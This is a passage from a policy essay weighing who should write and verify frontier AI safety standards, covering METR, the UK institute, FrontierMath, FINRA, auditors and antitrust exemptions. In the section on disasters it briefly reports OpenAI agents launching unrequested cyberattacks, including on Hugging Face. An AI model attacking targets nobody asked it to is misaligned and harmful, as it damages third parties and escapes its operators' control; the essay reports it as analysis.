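The same answer promised details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, so the institute may soon write criteria as well as run tests. Governments have conflicts of interest too. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, objected to Matt Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder, after taking a senior job at Anthropic. ARIA does not test Anthropic's models, but Clifford had also advised the Prime Minister on AI. A rule on outside jobs would protect a public evaluator's independence more than public funding alone does.

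### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, up from about 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch's contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

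OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of the solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was preparing a set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because the public version was a different model from the one in December, OpenAI had used more computing power, and the two tests covered different selections of problems. But anyone wanting to rule out cheating had to rely on OpenAI's verbal promise.

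OpenAI's funding was probably the least of these problems, since someone has to pay mathematicians to write hundreds of original questions. If Epoch had announced the funding at the start and kept the solutions to itself, few people would have complained. Epoch later said it should have insisted on being more open with its contributors. A safety standard that adopts a company-funded test should require disclosure of the funding and a set of questions the company has never seen.

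### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year without their permission. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and whistleblower protection. The institute selects the indicators and collects the evidence, and seven outside experts give the grades. This July, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

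No developer writes these criteria. For safety frameworks, the institute used indicators from the non-profit SaferAI, which draws on risk management in other dangerous industries. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of SaferAI, had assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Those criteria did not come from the frameworks being assessed, whereas the Frontier Model Forum mostly describes what its members already do.

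The Future of Life Institute gets little access to the companies. Only five of the nine answered its survey, and it must assume that official reports are truthful. It acknowledges that it cannot easily tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. So a company could improve its grade by publishing more without changing its practices, though more disclosure is useful in itself.

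Outsiders can also have interests. Companies score higher on one indicator for answering the institute's survey, and on another for endorsing a 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit superintelligence for the time being. The effect on the overall grade is small because the institute averages six areas, and these are two of the ten indicators in one area. If a grader weighted all ten equally, moving from the lowest mark to the highest on both would add about 0.14 points on a scale that runs to 4.3, which is less than Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI. But a difference that small could affect closer rankings lower in the table, where Z.ai, which answered the survey, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

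| Question | METR at Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | FrontierMath in 2024 | Future of Life Institute index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria? | METR, partly using Anthropic's own threshold | The institute, sometimes with material from developers | Epoch and its mathematicians | The institute, with SaferAI |
| Who pays? | METR's donors; Anthropic gave tokens | Taxpayers | OpenAI | The institute |
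| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | The government, if the developer agrees | OpenAI hired Epoch | The institute |
| Who controls access? | Anthropic | The developer | OpenAI could see most solutions | Companies decide what to disclose |
| Who may publish? | METR, after redactions | The institute | Epoch, but its contract delayed disclosure of the funding | The institute |
| Who can impose consequences? | Nobody outside Anthropic | Not the institute | Nobody | Nobody |

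The most common gap, shown in the bottom row, is that none of these evaluators can stop a release. They can embarrass a company, and that sometimes works.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is a private, non-profit body that oversees a little over 3,000 American brokerage firms. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels generally has to leave the business.

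Member firms fund FINRA through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA also collects fines but does not count on them when setting its budget, so that its staff have less reason to fine firms for the money. Member firms elect some of the governors, but FINRA's by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors.

FINRA must submit most proposed rules to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, which publishes them for comment and then approves or rejects them. Some changes, such as those to fees, take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative, inspect FINRA and remove its officers for serious failures. A firm or broker that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

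This supervision grew partly out of a failure by FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, to police the dealers who belonged to it. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that dealers in many large Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had not policed the dealers properly and that they had too much influence over it. The NASD had to spend an extra $100 million on supervision over five years and give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board.

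An internal review in 2009 found that FINRA had missed several chances to uncover Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud, even though at least five sources had warned it between 2003 and 2005. Critics cite this as proof that an industry cannot police itself. But the SEC had suspected Stanford since 1997 and also failed to stop the fraud, so a government regulator alone might have done no better.

Firms have the opposite complaint, that FINRA has too much power for a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because it thought Congress had probably given a private organisation too much unsupervised power. The Constitution may therefore require government supervision of a body with compulsory membership and real penalties.

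| Feature | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law | Undecided; no law requires it |
| Funding | Members' fees | Probably the industry |
| Board | More public than industry governors | Undecided; founders have discussed former officials for senior posts |
| Rules | The SEC approves most of them | No outside approval |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not explained |
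| Appeals | To the SEC, then the courts | None announced |
| Supervision | The SEC | None at launch |

The AI companies' plan so far uses FINRA's source of funding but lacks most of the restraints that make that funding tolerable. If three founders shared the costs equally, each could cut the budget by a third by leaving, which no brokerage firm can do to FINRA. The companies did ask for federal oversight, and the US Treasury wants a "FINRA for AI" that reports to a Treasury official, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. That would fill the last row of the table, though a single official appointed by the president is a weaker safeguard than public approval of each rule and a right of appeal.

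### A standards board modelled on accounting

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks that the Treasury's plan and every other plan for an American AI regulator are flawed because the president would control the regulator. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* this June, the president controls every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. Gadinis would instead have an independent board write the requirements for frontier developers, and a separate group of auditors verify that each developer had met them.

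Accounting is the model for an independent standards body. In 1973 the profession's own organisations set up an international committee in London to write accounting standards, and for 25 years, in Gadinis's words, "it was a club". The SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board took over, whose members worked full-time, gave up their positions at firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not the standards it writes. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

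Critics of the accounting board have long worried about its donors. During the board's fundraising in 2001, the energy company Enron considered giving it $500,000. Enron's auditor wrote in an email that an Enron executive wanted to know whether the gift would bring "any formal or informal access" to the process. Enron never paid. The separation between the fundraisers and the board is a good reply to the critics, because a donor could at most have bought a meeting with people who do not write standards. A compulsory levy on AI developers would be safer still, because nobody would have to ask them for money.

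Political pressure is harder to keep out. During the 2008 financial crisis, the European Union threatened to override the board. Within days, the board changed a rule on how banks value their assets, without its usual consultation. Gadinis's design also needs a regulator strong enough to force the companies to give up control, as the SEC did. If the SEC now answers to the president, so would any American agency that took on this role for AI. Gadinis could reply that the veto covers only appointments, and that regulators from several countries share it.

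### Brookings's conditions for the companies' offer

At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body led by the United States that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), from a Washington research institute, called the proposal "obviously self-serving" but urged governments to accept it on two conditions. Governments and civil society must take part as well as companies, and the results must be enforceable. (Google and Meta donate to Brookings, which says that donations did not influence the article.)

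Brookings also wanted the standards to go beyond technical safety and set expectations for how companies behave in the market, such as whether they give smaller developers access to computing power. This goes well beyond what the companies offered, and they would probably resist it.

Brookings pointed to finance for examples of enforcement. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989, writes rules against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted, which makes banks wary of dealing with them. National regulators enforce the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Critics of the task force object that a few dozen members, mostly richer countries, wrote the rules that can put poorer countries on the blacklist. Its defenders answer that regional bodies give other countries some say, and that voluntary rules had done little to stop money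 laundering.

Wider participation may also achieve less than Brookings hopes. Consumer and worker groups have no votes in the EU's standards work. In a G7 body, such groups would need both votes and money for experts, or they would mostly be observers.

### Accredited private auditors

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has a more detailed plan for the auditors. Its founder, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. AVERI wants a profession of private auditors who get deep and secure access to confidential information and check both a developer's safety claims and its systems and practices against a standard. It does not intend to carry out audits itself.

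AVERI proposes four assurance levels to show how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, roughly as outside evaluators do now. At the highest, they would monitor a developer continuously and should be able to catch it even if it tried to deceive them. Governments could rely on audits at this level in an international treaty. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic went well beyond a quick test of a finished model but fell far short of the highest level.

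Critics often object that companies would choose and pay their auditors. Arthur Andersen, for example, approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. AVERI proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties and fixing the terms of the work so that a company cannot shape the outcome. With accreditation, an auditor that passed a dangerous developer could also lose its licence. Drawing on the Gujarat experiment, a public body could go further by collecting a fee from every developer, assigning the auditors and having a second team repeat some of the tests.

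Auditors might also be hard to find, since the people who understand frontier models best can earn far more by building them. Auditing only a few of the largest developers at first would reduce the number of auditors needed, but it would not close the gap in pay. A good auditor also would not make up for a bad standard. If a committee writes a recall requirement that excludes safe open-weight models, an accredited auditor who applies it correctly will fail those models.

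### Testing by governments

A government laboratory could choose its own tests, publish the results and, if a law allowed it, demand access and block a release. It would not depend on developers for business. It is the only one of these designs that could do well on all six questions. Similarly, the European Commission can bypass a committee that companies dominate by using its power to write common specifications.

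Gadinis's objection is strongest here, because a president who can dismiss the head of the laboratory can also ask for a convenient result. The administration might treat a favoured company leniently or delay a rival that had annoyed it. Ruberry reports that there is already concern in Britain and elsewhere about the secrecy of the Trump administration's AI security framework.

Supporters of public testing can reply that a second government makes such a result harder to hide. If an American laboratory passed a model and the British institute found that it would help with a cyberattack, the two would have to explain the difference. This requires that both have access to the same model with the same tools and are free to publish, but at present the developer can refuse to give the British institute access.

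## Whether the record of other industries carries over to frontier AI

As long as developers can turn government testers away, the public has to rely largely on standards and tests that the developers helped to write. The evidence against relying on them comes mostly from older products such as boilers, conduit and cars. Applying it to frontier AI takes an argument with four premises:

1. Firms that write safety standards have the means and a motive to favour their own designs.
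2. They have often done so.
3. The conditions that allowed it also hold in frontier AI.
4. Present safeguards would not prevent it.

If all four premises are true, nobody should trust a company-written AI standard without outside checks. Each premise is open to reasonable objections, some of which succeed.

### Means and motive

AI companies partly accept the first premise themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's risks more acute. If commercial pressure can make a company careless with a model, it can presumably also affect what the company proposes in a committee.

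Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, agreed with the warning and applied it to its author. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". That goes too far, because SawStop stood to make a lot of money from a rule that would also have prevented finger injuries.

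Amodei had already answered the charge of self-interest in August. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he said Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slowed down frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. He noted that many of the rules it supported exempted companies below a certain size. This is decent evidence that Anthropic isn't trying to crush the smallest developers. But startups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them the burden of compliance, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Exemptions also don't help a competitor just above the limit, or one that grows past it.

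A company can influence its competitors without a committee. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then became "much more interested" in the practice. Amodei calls this a race to the top and thinks it works best when the company setting the example is in the lead. It may well have made the industry safer. But a practice that suits a closed service could also spread this way, without a vote, to companies it suits badly.

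### How often firms have favoured themselves

The word "often" in the second premise is hard to defend. Court cases are a biased sample, because firms with money and evidence are more likely to sue. If courts had found ten rigged standards, the true number might be ten, or two hundred if outsiders discover only one case in twenty.

Committees also sometimes refuse what a powerful member wants. IEEE's driving group removed most of Mobileye's model from its standard, and the European AI committee rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as the basis for quality management, although large American companies had pushed for it. In both cases, people with different interests could read the text closely and influence it. A committee of three companies that agree would not have that protection.

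However, the argument only requires that firms have sometimes, rather than often, favoured themselves and that outsiders were slow to find out. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI standard wrongly shuts out an equally safe model, at a cost of $200 million to its developer and customers. An outside check that catches half of such mistakes would save $5 million on average. If the check costs $2 million, it is worth doing unless the chance of a mistake is below 2%. These figures are invented, but they show why a standards body might pay for a check even if most companies behave well.

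### How far frontier AI resembles older industries

Steel and plastic conduit were plainly different products, whereas the leading AI developers train broadly similar models. The developers differ mainly on open weights, and the large companies are themselves divided on that.

Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the 77 signatories of a July 2026 letter defending open-weight models, according to The Logic's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley's defence of open AI models*. Anthropic had not signed. The letter also defended distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, which an Anthropic executive called "IP theft and industrial espionage". So two of the three companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) are publicly committed to open models and would find it awkward to vote for a ban on them. But signing a letter is easy, and a requirement to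 be able to withdraw a model would have much the same effect as a ban. The three companies' interests coincide on other clauses. For example, none of them has a commercial reason to object to a test that only large companies can afford.

Another objection is that a disaster would hurt every developer, so the companies will want good standards. Amodei makes a version of this point about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

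Fear of a disaster gives companies a reason to make standards strict, but it protects competitors less, because a strict standard can still be biased against them. Some of the steel companies may have sincerely worried about toxic fumes. Similarly, three developers of closed models could sincerely fear stolen or misused models, write a demanding recall clause and never test whether an open-weight model could be equally safe.

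AI methods also change quickly, so an unfair test may not last. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified 18 months after helping to create it. A developer that fails a bad AI test might wait only a year for a new one, while a boiler maker could be stuck with a bad clause for much longer. But a year is a long time in this market, where OpenAI's best score on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 rose ninefold between July and November. A developer that lost those four months to a faulty test might never win back its customers. A standards body that rewrites its tests every few months also has to make many more decisions, and outsiders have less time to examine each one.

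In other respects, conditions are worse in AI. The maker of the cool heater could buy a rival's heater in a shop, tip it onto cotton and publish the result, but nobody can buy the unfiltered version of Claude. Even METR could study Anthropic from inside only with the company's permission and subject to its redactions.

Required safety tests may earn money for a developer's competitors. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* warns that a handful of companies control frontier models and that AI depends on other concentrated markets, such as cloud computing. If a standard required a test that used a lot of computing power, a small developer might have to rent the computers from Google or Microsoft. The test would then work a little like SawStop's patent royalty, since a company that helped write the standard would earn money whenever a competitor tried to meet it.

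The record of older industries is therefore a poor guide to disputes about how to build a model, because there have been few of those so far. It is more useful for disputes about test methods, evidence and cost, where AI companies' advantage over outsiders is at least as large as the steel makers' was, and may be larger.

### The developers' case for writing the standards

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI give three main reasons for a large industry role: expertise, speed and the danger of a race to lower safety. But they want different arrangements. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block a model's release from the agency's first day. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed a "federal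 framework that sets consistent safety requirements", but thought the companies could start work before it existed.

Hassabis emphasizes expertise the most. According to SiliconANGLE, he proposes that companies supply most of the computing power and technical talent, while a board of "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives" leads the work. Adopting such a board would address some of the objections to SAFA's founders. But board members without their own laboratory may have to accept whatever tests the companies' engineers bring them.

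The companies' expertise is real, but it has not always shown up in their proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's June framework for federal regulation was much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing. OpenAI left much of that work to policymakers. (Its playbook for outside evaluators, published a month earlier, was more detailed about test methods.)

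Speed is a stronger argument. Hassabis told Axios that a new body could be ready in "months" and that other leaders broadly agreed that "this is where the industry needs to go" (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). At first, developers would voluntarily share models with the body up to 30 days before release. According to Borak, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued in Europe that fast-changing industry practices could deal with cyber risks if government oversight developed alongside them.

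This argument has persuaded some people who dislike self-regulation. The Washington Examiner published an attack on FINRA and similar bodies as opaque, unaccountable and "an administrative state inside the administrative state". Less than a year later, its *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued that such a body might be right for AI, which "moves on a different clock" from federal rulemaking.

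But company involvement does not guarantee speed. The European AI committee missed two deadlines even though companies and consultancies probably supplied about half its members. Three companies could certainly work faster, partly because they would leave out the people most likely to object. The Cato Institute (2026) describes an alternative in which independent technical organisations regularly update the tests and accredited evaluators apply them. That might be nearly as quick if someone paid for the staff and computers.

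Competition can lead a developer to release a model even when a delay would prevent more damage than it costs. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose a developer could reduce the chance of a $300 billion disaster by one percentage point by delaying a model for three months, at a cost of $1 billion in lost sales. The delay would prevent $3 billion in damage on average. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, the delay would save it only $300 million, so it would probably release the model. If all its competitors had to wait too, it would lose fewer sales and might accept the delay.

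Some companies do accept such costs alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed some of its training. The delay counts against the view that Anthropic's talk of safety is only marketing, although a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes.

The example justifies a common rule but doesn't show who should write it. A government could impose the same three-month delay. And if the rule is voluntary, a developer can still gain by breaking it. According to another Lawfare article, the Frontier Model Forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. The race is therefore a good reason to make standards binding, but a weak one for letting the companies write them.

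### Objections from smaller developers and other critics

Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, has made a milder objection than its chief executive's charge of a "cartel". She said in AFP's *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult* (2026) that the company's focus on business customers shaped its view of risk and helped it cut through fear-mongering about hypothetical scenarios.

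A company that sells software to banks might reasonably ask why it should pay to test whether its model can help make biological weapons. If the model can't, a cheap first test should show that, and a fair standard would let the company stop there. But Pineau spoke in May, before the attacks by OpenAI's agents made it harder to call AI hacking hypothetical. Cohere, like Anthropic, also has an obvious interest in the question, because it saves money if regulators decide that the risks are exaggerated.

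Other critics object to the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" and proposed their own way to structure safety talks until Washington had better leadership. "Ruse" implies that the companies are insincere, which is hard to prove. A better objection is that even if they sincerely want to discuss safety, they could use the same meetings to learn each other's plans, and an exemption would remove one reason to be careful.

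Karpf's main complaint was about enforcement. He rejected Amodei's comparison of METR with bank supervisors, who matter because the government can impose serious penalties.

### Antitrust law and Hovenkamp's distinction

Antitrust law is a safeguard that already applies to everyone, including companies that would rather avoid ANSI's rules on balance and appeals. But it can also hinder cooperation on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter developers from testing models jointly or sharing information, even where this is clearly beneficial.

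Three days after Amodei's September essay, the American antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp argued that a properly constructed standards body is a promising way to manage AI's risks, but a "naked" agreement to restrain innovation is not (*Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, 2026). He said competitors "cannot be trusted" to choose the best amount of innovation because they will choose the most profitable amount, which is almost certainly much less. A court might tolerate an agreement to restrain innovation if the threat were grave enough, but courts have generally not done so.

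Hovenkamp was more confident about standards bodies than most critics of AI companies are. He thought legislation was too slow and too exposed to interest groups. Courts have accepted private standards since a 1925 case about maple flooring, and members of a standards body may agree not to use a product the body has identified as unsafe. Courts set limits in cases such as *Allied Tube* and *Hydrolevel*, in which competitors corrupted the process.

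Amodei's plan includes both standards and restraints, the two categories Hovenkamp separates. In its second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on "common safety standards" and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". A published hacking test with a pass mark is clearly a standard, and a promise by three companies to release nothing before June is clearly a restraint. A rule that no model may score more than five points above the best one on sale looks like a standard, but it would also control the pace of competition.

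Hovenkamp's distinction is less useful to a developer that fails a biased test. He notes that a challenger can usually show that an industry-wide standards body has market power. The challenger must then show discrimination or plainly unreasonable conduct. An open-weight developer would struggle to do that if the recall clause applied to everyone and the committee had a plausible safety reason for it. Antitrust law is therefore a bigger obstacle to an agreed slowdown, which might make the public safer, than to an unfair clause in a carefully run standard.

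### The Banks-Schiff exemption

In July 2026 Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an exemption as an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2026), companies could share information or help each other in good faith to reduce certain AI risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control and the theft of models by hostile countries. They could also coordinate to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI, as long as they first described the risk and the planned restriction to the Attorney General in writing.

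The amendment has some sensible limits. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that safety was its exclusive purpose, meaning that any other purposes were insubstantial. Companies receiving information would need internal controls on how they used it.

But the companies would only have to notify the Attorney General, who would not have to approve the plan. The notice would be exempt from disclosure, so competitors might not learn of it. The clause that rules out price-fixing and boycotts refers only to the provision on sharing information, not to the one on coordinated delays.

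| What several large companies might agree | Under Hovenkamp's distinction | Under the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| To publish a common hacking test with a pass mark | A standard, which courts would probably accept if the process was fair | Protects information shared to develop the test |
| To release no new models before June | A bare restraint, which courts would probably reject | Allowed after notice, if safety was the exclusive purpose |
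| To refuse to host powerful open-weight models | Depends on whether a fair process had found the models unsafe | Possibly allowed after notice |

Of the agreements, the one about hosting should worry smaller developers. The companies' lawyers could argue that it limited the "deployment" of dangerous AI. A court might reject this argument, because the amendment protects exchanges of information and assistance but does not expressly protect a refusal to deal. Congress could remove the doubt by applying the ban on boycotts to both parts and requiring the Attorney General to publish at least a summary of each notice.

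The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which left it available for later debate. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Congress does not appear to have enacted an exemption by early December. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

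### The consumer lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent other subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their allegation that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions worth less.

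The plaintiffs rely heavily on the fact that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed with the essay on the day it appeared. They will probably need evidence of private commitments, because endorsing an essay is not the same as agreeing to delay a product. The Information reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body even before the essay. That shows the companies were in contact, but in Hovenkamp's view they can lawfully set up such a body.

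Amodei had foreseen some of the difficulty and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

The court does not seem to have ruled in the case by early December. Even if the plaintiffs won, it would do little for a developer like Cohere, because the suit is about the pace of development, not whether any test is fair. If the companies became afraid to meet at all, they might also stop doing useful work such as sharing incident reports.

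### What antitrust experts told the Chamber of Commerce

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether AI companies needed special protection if they agreed that safety required a slower or coordinated release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026)). The Chamber did not attribute the answers to named experts, so readers can't check whether any of them advise AI companies.

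One expert opposed an exemption because industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought a standards body could address safety under existing law. A third doubted antitrust agencies should weigh safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case in which the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would endanger the public. The Court rejected that defense. The same expert still wanted guidance, which agencies can change more easily than Congress can change a law.

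Several experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a group whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. This would suit SAFA well because the founders could submit their voting rules, their appeals process and a sample standard, and the department could object before anyone lost a customer. A favourable letter would not stop a consumer or competitor from suing. It also would not show that a test was technically fair, since the department's lawyers are no better able than a judge to decide how long a hacking test should run.

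Liability for accidents is another safeguard against standards that are too lax. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that compliance with a federal regime should not give a company immunity from claims under state law. If a company knew it could still lose a lawsuit after passing a weak test, it would have less reason to want the test weak. But liability doesn't help a competitor that a standard shuts out, because keeping a safe product off the market doesn't cause an accident.

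### The conclusion that survives

The objections are consistent with a weaker conclusion than general distrust of company-written standards. Companies can draft AI safety standards, but governments, insurers and large customers should not make one compulsory until people with no stake in the result have checked the clauses that determine which models pass. The checkers would need the developers' test data and enough access to repeat the most important tests. They would also need to test at least one model whose developer did not help draft the standard.

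This conclusion doesn't depend on AI companies being dishonest or biased standards being common. However, a check that takes six months could delay a test for a new and dangerous ability. If the risk is urgent, a standards body could adopt a temporary test at once, with an expiry date, and complete the check before renewing it.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about the fourth premise, that present safeguards are not enough. Amodei, Hassabis and Karpf all want outside scrutiny of the companies, but they differ over how much power the outsider needs and how much the companies should be allowed to do before the outsider has it. Hovenkamp and most of the Chamber's experts think existing antitrust law can distinguish real safety work from collusion. It probably can when companies simply agree to slow down, but a judge will have a much harder time deciding whom a 100-million-token limit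 in a testing standard was meant to help.
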